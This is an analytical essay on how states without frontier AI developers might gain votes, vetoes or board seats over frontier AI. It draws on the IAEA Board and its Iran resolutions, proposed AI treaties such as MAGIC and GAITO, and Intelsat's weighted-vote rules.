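# Votes, vetoes and board seats for states without frontier AI

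## Decision rights and who holds them today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems, so those two countries are for now the frontier states. Every other country is a non-frontier state. What the companies build will affect these countries' economies and security, but they have almost no formal say in it. Researchers, diplomats and a few company heads have proposed giving non-frontier states decision rights, which are formal powers to approve, block or help decide an action. The proposals range from a seat on the board of an international agency to a key that an AI system needs to run. Much of the debate concerns middle powers such as Japan, the Netherlands and Canada, which host no frontier developer but have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to bargain.

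Suppose an American company has finished training a model much stronger than any on the market and plans to release it next month. Which governments can stop the release?

The company that develops a model makes the initial decision about whether to release it. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, concluded that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories, and that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine those companies' models independently. The US government comes closest to being able to stop a release, though it is hard to say how close. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) described an American approach of executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. US policy has since come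 to include pre-release reviews of frontier models, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, but these reviews let the government stop a release only if it can refuse approval. CEIAS also mentions that Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. A frontier state can therefore cut other countries off from a model, but those countries cannot prevent its development.

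Other governments can close their own markets. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model within the Union. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted on narrower grounds, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks. Such orders cost a company revenue, which gives governments some leverage, but the company can still train the model, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone who copies them can run the model, and a later order to the company won't stop them.

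### Degrees of say

"Having a say" covers at least five different things.

- **Being informed.** The state learns of the release, perhaps early enough to patch its networks or warn its banks. It cannot change the decision.
- **Being consulted.** The developer or its government asks for the state's opinion first, and is free to ignore the answer.
- **A vote.** The state's opinion counts under a fixed rule. The state can still lose.
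- **A veto.** One member can stop the decision alone, either because the rules give it that power or because its share of the votes is large enough.
- **A physical veto.** The state holds a technical means of stopping the system, such as a shared off-switch, or one part of a split key without which the model will not run.

If Canada had a legal veto over a model running in a Texas data centre, the veto would work only as long as the company, and ultimately the US government, chose to honour it. Their willingness would matter much less if Canada held part of the key needed to unlock the model, at least as long as nobody had an unlocked copy.

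Governments need information just as much when they have more formal power. A government that must vote on a release within two weeks, and has only the test results the developer chose to send, has very little basis for deciding how to vote.

### The decisions at stake

Outsiders might want a say in decisions besides release. These differ in how visible they are and in whether anyone can undo them.

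- **Starting a large training run.** Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's weights using enormous amounts of data. A frontier run takes a great many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. Stopping it means that the model never exists.
- **Setting the model's goals.** The developer chooses what the model will do, what it will refuse and whose instructions come first. These choices leave few traces that a foreign government could check.
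- **Deploying the model.** This includes selling access to customers, and also using the model inside the company. A developer can put an unreleased model to work on building the next one, so a right that covers only public release misses a good deal.
- **Releasing the weights.** Nobody can recall them afterwards. A right to object has to come before the release or it is worthless.
- **Pausing.** Here the training or use is already under way and somebody wants it to stop. A board that meets twice a year would be too slow.
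- **Inspecting.** Inspectors or instruments check what the developer actually did. Most of the other rights depend on this one.

A state might sensibly want more say over some decisions than others, such as a veto over the release of model weights but only consultation on ordinary deployments.

### How the voting rule changes what a vote can do

Suppose that five states, A to E, form a body with the power to order a pause in a training run. Only A and B are frontier states. The body could give every state one vote, or it could use weighted voting, with votes in proportion to something such as contributions or economic size. In the weighted version, A has 45 of the 100 votes, B has 25, C has 15, D has 10 and E has 5.

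| Rule | Who can order the pause | Who can prevent the order |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; 3 of 5 needed | Any three states | Any three states |
| One state, one vote; 4 of 5 needed | Any four states | Any two states |
| Weighted votes; more than 50 needed | A with B, C or D; or B, C, D and E together | A with any other state; or B, C and D together |
| Weighted votes; 75 needed | A and B with any other state; or A, C, D and E together | A alone; B with any other state; or C, D and E together |
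| Two chambers (A and B; C, D and E); majority in each | A and B with two of the other three | A alone; B alone; or any two of C, D and E |

Under the first rule, C, D and E can halt A's programme even if A and B, the only states with programmes, both object. This makes equal votes attractive to non-frontier states and gives A and B an obvious reason to stay out. The second rule requires a supermajority, a required share above one half. Any two states then form a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a decision, so A and B can shield each other.

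Weighted voting produces odder results. With a simple majority of the weighted votes, A can pass a decision with the support of any one of B, C or D. Without A, all four of the others must agree. B's 25 votes therefore have the same effect as D's 10. Political scientists distinguish a member's share of votes from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the outcome, and the two can differ greatly. If the threshold rises to 75, A gains a veto, even though the rules never mention one, because the others have only 55 votes between them.

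The last row shows chamber voting, in which separate groups of members must each approve a decision. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, uses a version of this. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, the Council's substantive decisions require two thirds of the members plus a majority in every chamber.

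All these results assume that training continues unless the body votes to pause it. If A instead needed the body's approval before starting a run, C, D and E could together stop it under the 75-vote rule by withholding their 30 votes. A's veto would not help it, since A would want the motion to pass. A non-frontier state negotiating over such a body might do better to push for this approval requirement than for a few more votes.

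No voting rule suits every state. According to Forethought's summary of the research, unanimity makes states willing to join because they can't be outvoted, but it slows decisions. Majority rule is quick but deters states that expect to lose. Weighted voting brings in powerful states but leaves weaker ones vulnerable. In a set of 266 international organisations from after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, though many bodies switch rules by issue.

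### The nuclear bargain, and the AI frontier in late 2026

States have faced a similar technology before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, but they gained no vote over the remaining arsenals.

Non-frontier states have no such treaty for AI, and they are far behind the leaders. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. The best Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, are some months behind, though Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Chinese models as catching up with their US rivals. Chatham House elsewhere puts China's expected AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion and private AI investment in the United States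 at $110 billion. These figures measure slightly different things, but the two countries together outspend the rest of the world.

Computing capacity is even more lopsided. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union that Camelli and de Mooij cite. More than 150 countries have no such centre.

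### What non-frontier states have now

**The United Nations.** Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting that the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in May 2027. Governments, companies, scientists and civil-society groups exchange experience there. Camelli and de Mooij describe the format as non-negotiating. Participants don't draft a treaty or take decisions, so the Dialogue needs no voting rule. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing offices.

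The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity and supply the Dialogue with evidence. In February 2026 the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, approved the forty experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Equal voting allowed other states to outvote a state with frontier AI. However, the panel they approved can report on frontier models but cannot order developers to do anything.

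Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce more, including a common framework for testing frontier models, with disclosure thresholds and baseline transparency requirements. That would leave non-frontier states much better informed but still unable to refuse a model's release. Chatham House is sceptical even of smaller steps. It argues that the UN generally cannot override the will of sovereign states on technology, and that deciding by consensus weakens texts towards the minimum every state will accept.

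An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and other risks. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched an international network of these bodies. China was not among the founders. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network gives them no vote through which to instruct a company.

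The best-equipped institutes can learn things about a model before the public does, which most governments cannot, but they largely depend on developers' permission. Chatham House found that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access agreements. It also notes that Britain in 2023 promised its institute £100 million over two years, while the major laboratories spend more than that in a single week. An institute that finds something alarming can tell its government and the developer, but it has no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

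China proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** (WAICO) in July 2025. Unlike the Dialogue and the network, it rests on a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the signatories and places the organisation outside the UN system. The first signatories included no major Western democracy (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

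Others have joined since. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that work to get it running was continuing, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China had become the first country to ratify the agreement three days earlier, in a vote reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

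WAICO's voting rules are unclear. The agreement covers decision procedures, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), and the members are to act on the principle of sovereign equality. That principle is equally compatible with one vote per state and with a consensus rule, and neither Xinhua nor the ministry said which the agreement contains.

WAICO's announced work does not include binding developers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Xinhua puts training and access for developing countries first, and adds that membership will bring no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Nothing in these descriptions would let the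 other members stop a Chinese laboratory, and the American laboratories are outside WAICO.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The seats on offer in Shanghai come with access to technology, which may be why many governments want them. CEIAS thinks WAICO appeals to states because of the AI capabilities it could bring them, and expects China to gain more from a standing group of states that back its positions at the UN than from shaping principles of governance. This arrangement roughly matches the technology half of the nuclear bargain, but the leading state makes no promise of restraint.

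### Four views on who should decide

People who find this arrangement unsatisfactory propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to give states equal votes on the board of an international agency, much as they have on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second is to weight votes by stake, so that a state which contributes more money, chips or use of the system has a larger share of the vote. The third, which fits several plans that heads of AI companies put forward in 2026, is for the leading states to decide among themselves and consult the rest. The fourth is for middle powers to rely on their hold over the chip supply chain and on their own AI projects, rather than count on getting a vote.

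## First view: equal votes on the board of an international agency

People who want states to vote as equals on frontier AI make two main arguments. The first is that whoever bears the risk should share in the decision. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, countries that had no part in building it would suffer too. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage and to struggle to restrain global technology companies on their own.

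The other argument is reciprocity. A limit on frontier AI would have to apply even in countries with no frontier developer, because otherwise companies could move their data centres there. Those countries would be giving up a technology they may want later, so they can reasonably ask for a say in return. Non-nuclear states asked for something similar in 1968. Two months after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, they used a UN conference to call for a broader Board of Governors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would inspect them. They wanted the Board to reflect "the views of a broad spectrum of the developing countries", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of its seats. India's delegate had made a sharper case in 1956, when twelve governments were drafting the agency's statute, warning that a few industrially advanced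 countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

The risk argument is a weaker case for *equal* votes than it first appears. If votes should match exposure to risk, they should be proportional to population, and India would need about two thousand times as many as Luxembourg. Reciprocity is a better argument for one state, one vote, because Luxembourg and India would each give up the same legal right to build.

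### How the IAEA Board works

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency of this kind. Since 1957 it has helped countries use nuclear technology and checked that they don't divert it to weapons. All its members, now about 180, meet once a year in a General Conference. The 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency between those meetings and handles suspected violations. Members can get a seat on the Board in two ways under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute.

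- **Designation.** Each year the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing uranium and other source materials. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas. If none of the ten is in a given area, the Board adds the most advanced member there. This usually makes thirteen seats.
- **Election.** The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the Far East and South East Asia with the Pacific one each. Two more seats float between areas. An elected member can't stand for the term that follows its own.

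Each member of the Board has one vote. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and all other decisions need a simple majority. The Board can extend the two-thirds requirement to other subjects by a simple majority vote. At least 24 members must be present.

Board members therefore have equal votes, but some states get seats more easily than others. Designated members help to choose next year's designated members, and the Statute sets no limit on how often the Board can name the same state. In 1969 the United States itself described the existing designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The other states, roughly 165 of them, take turns in 22 seats, so each could expect a two-year term about once every fifteen years, although the wait varies a good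 deal by region.

An AI board on this pattern would give standing seats to the United States, China and perhaps a dozen other technically strong countries. Japan or Canada might benefit, but Kenya would have a vote only from time to time.

The IAEA's first Board also reserved seats for suppliers. Of its 23 seats, two were for producers of source materials and one was for a provider of technical assistance. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued that without the producers there would be no agency. The supplier seats were abolished in 1973, when the Board was enlarged. The closest parallel in AI would be seats for countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

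### Changing who sits on the Board

African governments learned early that an informal promise of a Board seat was less reliable than a rule. Some states that negotiated the Statute believed they had informally agreed that one of the unallocated elected seats would go to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for such a seat at the first election, in 1957, and lost. In 1961 the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board to give the region more seats, but it elected no African country at that session. Britain then proposed that two African states sit on the Board without votes. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, though a few Board members called the arrangement "second-class membership".

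The Board grew to 25 members in 1963, to 34 in 1973 and then to 35 with an extra seat for China. In 1999 the General Conference approved a further amendment that would expand it to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment is still not in force because two thirds of all IAEA members must accept it, and the IAEA's legal office points out that this number rises whenever a new state joins. According to Mayhew, the amendment needed 96 acceptances in 2007 and 120 in 2025, when it had 68. It gains fewer than two acceptances a year, so it is barely getting closer to the target.

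A second condition may be harder to meet. The Board must adopt a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm the list by a 90% majority. Nobody has produced a list that the members will accept. Arab governments would not agree to put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. Twelve states belong to no group at all, which makes them ineligible for an elected seat. Kazakhstan was in that position for more than three decades, until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference.

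The founders of an AI agency would therefore probably have to keep their first seating formula for a long time. This is awkward because the ranking of countries in AI can change within a couple of years and depends heavily on the measure chosen. In 1988 an IAEA working group compared six ways of allocating seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. An AI agency could allocate seats by computing capacity, the quality of national models, chip production or population, and each measure would produce a different board.

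A larger board also has drawbacks. When IAEA members discussed a Board of 44 in the 1980s, the United States warned that consensus would be harder to reach and administration more expensive. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that more medium-sized non-nuclear states would gain seats and that the Board would become more transparent. The American objection would matter more for an AI board that might have to act within days than it does for the IAEA.

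### The votes on Iran

The Board's treatment of Iran is good evidence of what equal votes can and can't do. On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). Safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, the United States, Britain and France voted in favour and Russia and China voted against, according to *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). Sixteen states without nuclear weapons also voted in favour, including Germany, Japan, Ecuador and Morocco. Burkina Faso cast the third vote against. Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution alone in the UN Security Council, but each had only one of the Board's 35 votes,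 and the resolution passed.

The same thing happened three more times over the next fifteen months.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is not complying with its safeguards obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and provide information about its uranium stockpile | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
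| September 2026 | The agency will report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The November tally comes from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and the June 2026 tally comes from Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). For September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. The 35th member did not vote because it was behind on its dues, diplomats said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

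These votes had legal consequences for Iran, but they did not get inspectors into the sites that mattered. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the first vote, and the United States followed, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities, arguing that the attacks made them unsafe to enter. The agency cannot verify what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

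The Board's own penalties are modest. Under Article XII of the Statute, it can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. For stronger penalties, the Board must report the case to the Security Council. It reported Iran in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. The Board's majority could outvote Russia and China, but each has a veto in the Council. In 2026 the Arms Control Association considered Council action unlikely for this reason, as both countries opposed the referral.

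The slow pace would also be a problem for AI. Fifteen months passed between the finding against Iran and the referral. A frontier developer could start a training run, finish it and release the model in that time.

### What the Board has no vote on

The most important limit on the precedent is that the votes concerned Iran's obligations as a non-nuclear state. The five recognised nuclear powers hold only five of the Board's 35 seats, so the other members could outvote them 30 to 5 on any question that came before it, but the size of the nuclear powers' arsenals never does. The NPT requires only non-nuclear states to accept comprehensive safeguards, and Article XII of the Statute covers the agency's own projects and arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards. Even with every non-nuclear vote on the Board, Brazil, Japan and Indonesia could not use it to remove an American or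 Chinese warhead.

A defender of the IAEA model could reply that the nuclear powers do accept some inspections. All five have signed voluntary offer agreements with the agency. Under these agreements, according to the IAEA, a government tells the agency which civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the agency picks some of them for safeguards.

These agreements leave control with the nuclear powers. Britain can withdraw facilities or material for reasons of national security, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from its nuclear regulator, the ONR. The American agreement excludes facilities "with direct national security significance", as quoted by the NRC, the American regulator. The agreements also cover few facilities. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists ten under safeguards across all five countries in 2022: three each in France and Britain, two in China,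 and one storage site each in Russia and the United States. The IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024. For that year, it concluded that material in the nuclear powers' selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the governments had withdrawn it as the agreements allow.

The voluntary inspections do show that non-nuclear states had some bargaining power. These states had complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the ONR explains that the nuclear powers' offers to accept inspections were meant to address that complaint. But the nuclear powers agreed only to share some of the inconvenience, and they gave the Board no authority over their weapons.

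An AI agency with the same scope would send inspectors to data centres in the Netherlands and Brazil, and to whichever American and Chinese ones those governments chose to offer. It might cover an even smaller share of frontier AI than the IAEA covers of nuclear activity. A government can open its power reactors to inspectors and keep them away from its warheads, because the two are separate objects. But companies and armed forces can use the same AI model, so a national-security exclusion could exempt nearly every system the agency was set up to watch.

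Before creating the IAEA, governments tried to establish stronger international control of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons. Mayhew describes six years of nearly fruitless debate in the commission over how much inspectors would be able to see. The UN then dissolved it. The nuclear powers later joined the IAEA, which asked much less of them.

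### AI agencies on the same model

Most proposals for an equal-vote AI agency try to fill this gap by covering the frontier states' own programmes. The most precise voting rules are in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like current methods.

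The treaty's *Article III* would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would have standing seats. All parties together would elect the other ten by region, for two-year terms. Each Council member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Most decisions would need a majority, including approval of a challenge inspection (one at a site where somebody suspects a violation). Appointing or recalling the agency's director-general would need two thirds.

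These rules give the elected members a great deal of power. With everyone present, an ordinary decision needs eight votes, so the ten elected members can outvote the five permanent members with two votes to spare. Appointing a director-general takes a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes, so the elected members could also do that even if all five permanent members were opposed. The five could not block a meeting by boycotting it unless at least one elected member joined them, because ten members are enough for a quorum. By contrast, a later draft treaty would cut the council to two states.

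The Council's control would be strongest over training. The treaty limits computation, the size of computing clusters and certain kinds of research, and the director-general can propose changes to those limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Council members seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, a far quicker procedure than any in the Iran case. Eight states could halt a planned American training run by approving a limit below its size, and they could order an inspection to check whether the company had gone ahead anyway. *Article III* gives the Council no vote on the release of a finished model or its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop such models from existing, so a release rule matters less to them than it would to a government worried about a model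 that already exists.

MAGIC would go further and put all frontier development in one laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work at least as well as people. Member states would outlaw training runs outside the joint laboratory that exceed a set amount of computation; the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would use export controls to keep advanced chips from states that did not join or broke the rules. Because the treaty would already ban private companies' frontier runs, no board would need to vote before stopping one.

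The remaining decisions would be made inside the laboratory. Its researchers would first build a model no more capable than existing ones and try to prove it safe. They would move to more capable models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for better methods. Somebody would have to judge whether a proof was good enough. Hausenloy and colleagues say that states now on the sidelines could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but they give no voting rule from which a member could work out how much influence it would have or over which of these decisions.

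They also expect broad participation in the ban but, for security reasons, narrow participation in the most advanced research. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member countries. MAGIC would therefore offer a country such as Kenya unspecified influence over work that its own scientists might not be able to see. The missing rule matters more than it would in an ordinary research consortium because MAGIC would be a monopoly, and a member that disliked the laboratory's choices would have promised not to build an alternative.

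Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes a UN body that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate a joint research programme and oversee deployment. In principle, it could stop both a training run and a release. A General Assembly would set its direction, and an Executive Council would handle enforcement. Christoph assures the major powers that they would keep "strategic influence" and smaller nations that they would have "guaranteed access" to the benefits. This sounds closer to an equal share of the benefits than to an equal share of control.

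*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) in which large AI companies would sit alongside governments. Bayer argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control some bottleneck, as the organisation that manages internet domain names does. GAITO's bottleneck would be application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. Companies that offer high-capability APIs would have to sign up to basic standards, and those that broke the standards could lose their access keys. This could cut a deployed model off from its customers if the member state where the company operates enforced the decision. It would not stop the company from training the model or using it in-house, and Bayer accepts that an AGI with no network connection could still act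 through people.

Governments would have a veto over GAITO's basic ethical standards, which is different from a veto over a model. If each government had a veto over standards, Canada could block one it thought too weak, but the United States could also block one it thought too strict, leaving American companies under their existing rules.

### Outvoting the states that would have to stop

One objection to equal votes, as in the five-state example, is that states with no frontier programme could outvote those that have one, giving the latter a reason to stay out. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members would be states other than the United States and China. Eight of them could vote for a tighter limit on training and lose very little, while American and Chinese companies would have to abandon their most valuable projects.

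The IAEA is a weaker precedent for equal votes than it may seem, because AI reverses who bears the burdens. Non-nuclear states carry most of the inspection duties under the NPT and hold a majority on the IAEA's Board, so the inspected countries also supervise the inspectors. A halt to frontier training would mainly restrict two countries, which would have only two votes between them. The principle that those who bear the obligations should control the decision supports the non-nuclear majority at the IAEA, but it would favour frontier states in an AI agency.

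Supporters of equal votes can reasonably reply that everyone bears the risk of not stopping. A frontier government that decides alone keeps most of the profit from a risky training run and bears only part of the risk, so it will tend to allow too many. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the loss to American companies is small beside the danger to everyone else. But the Council could do a lot of economic damage for little benefit if the danger is much smaller than they think, and the states that voted for the limit would bear only a small part of that damage. How bad it is for small states to outvote the leaders therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the technology turns out to be, which governments disagree about and a voting rule can't settle.

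The Soviet Union stayed in the IAEA despite being regularly outvoted. In 1961 it complained of an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies on the agency's Board. It lost again in 1970 over the Board's enlargement, when 20 of the 25 members backed the Western-supported text and only Czechoslovakia and Hungary sided with the Soviet Union. The General Conference then passed that text by 54 votes to 9, as Mayhew records. But these votes were about seats, and no majority could restrict Soviet weapons, so the Soviet case is weak evidence that the United States or China would stay in a body that voted to halt their leading laboratories.

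Raising the threshold gives the frontier states only limited protection. If the fifteen-member Council needed two thirds for every decision, six members could block a proposal, so the United States and China would have to find four allies. They could block a proposal alone only if the threshold were fourteen votes, but then any other two members could block it too, including two that a developer or its government had persuaded to help. Chamber voting, with the frontier states in a chamber of their own, avoids this problem but lets the United States and China refuse any limit.

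The founders of the IAEA built a simpler safeguard into the conditions for starting the agency. Eighteen states had to ratify the Statute, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the smaller members could not create an agency to regulate nuclear powers that had stayed away. The Statute also lets a member withdraw if it is unwilling to accept an amendment, and for any reason once the Statute has been in force for five years. If an AI treaty had a similar exit, eight votes could achieve less, since the United States could leave instead of accepting a tighter limit.

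## Second view: votes in proportion to stake, and the Intelsat precedent

The second view holds that the United States will share control only under rules that leave it with most of the votes, because it can build frontier AI without anyone's permission. On this view, non-frontier states should accept a minority share and bargain over which decisions also need some of their votes. This would give them a modest check, which they don't have now.

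Votes in proportion to stake can also be defended as fair, because the members that fund and use a project most lose the most money when it goes badly. But a catastrophe would hurt countries that had contributed nothing too, so the practical argument is stronger.

The main precedent for this view is Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that any feasible international AGI project has to be attractive to the United States, and that Intelsat was attractive while giving allies some influence. By contrast, Forethought's survey of voting rules tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority lost the United States as a member because it would not weight votes.

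### A leader that could have gone alone

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. Their suggestions included a global satellite network.

The likely alternative was a private network. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was planning a system of medium-altitude satellites that needed expensive ground stations. The US government wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did, but it expected AT&T to neglect them because most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe.

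The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created Comsat, a private company mandated to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares, and the general public held the other half. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Within a month the government had decided to keep the negotiations out of the UN. According to Forethought, the government feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would want one vote per state. It negotiated with the Europeans instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance them.

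American officials expected their position to weaken with time. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". It also predicted that Europe might let Comsat manage an interim system in return for assurances about the permanent one, which was the deal eventually made.

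The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They could still bargain as a group. Comsat wanted to talk to each government separately, but in March the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to US State Department records. They did negotiate together, and the interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act.

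### The interim voting rule

The members ran Intelsat through an Interim Communications Satellite Committee. Each member's quota determined both its share of the costs and its number of votes. The negotiators based quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the US share. Soviet diplomats complained in June 1964 that this measure gave the United States majority control and largely ignored television.

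The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave the United States 61.0 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each. Ten smaller European members shared the remaining 5.7. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1, which looks like a slip, because the other members' votes add up to 39.0.

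The correct figure matters because new members' quotas could total at most 17, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The United States could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.63 votes, which is still a majority. From a starting share of 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9, just short of a majority.

The Committee had to try for unanimity first. If it failed, the number of allied votes the United States needed depended on the subject.

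| Decision | Votes needed on top of the US share | Allies whose votes were enough, for example | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | None | None needed | The United States |
| Fourteen listed matters | 12.5 | Britain with France or West Germany; or Canada, Australia and Japan with any one of those three | The United States; or the Europeans as a bloc |
| Four of the fourteen, for the first satellites only, after 60 days without a decision | 8.5 | Canada, Australia and Japan | The United States; or the Europeans with Canada, Australia or Japan |

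The fourteen matters covered most of what a member would care about, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and Comsat's pay as manager.

At the start, the 12.5-vote requirement made some European support necessary, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. The Europeans together had 30.5 votes, but they could block a proposal only if Britain, France and West Germany all opposed it, because any one of the three could pass it by siding with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. France and West Germany together had 12.2 votes, so they could not meet the requirement by themselves.

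The fallback weakened the Europeans' position further. If the Committee had not settled the satellite type, a budget category, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5. Britain's quota of 8.4 was just short of this, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions by two months but not stop them. The fallback applied only to the first satellites, due in 1965, and to the system meant to reach basic global coverage in 1967. Decisions about later generations of satellites always needed the full 12.5.

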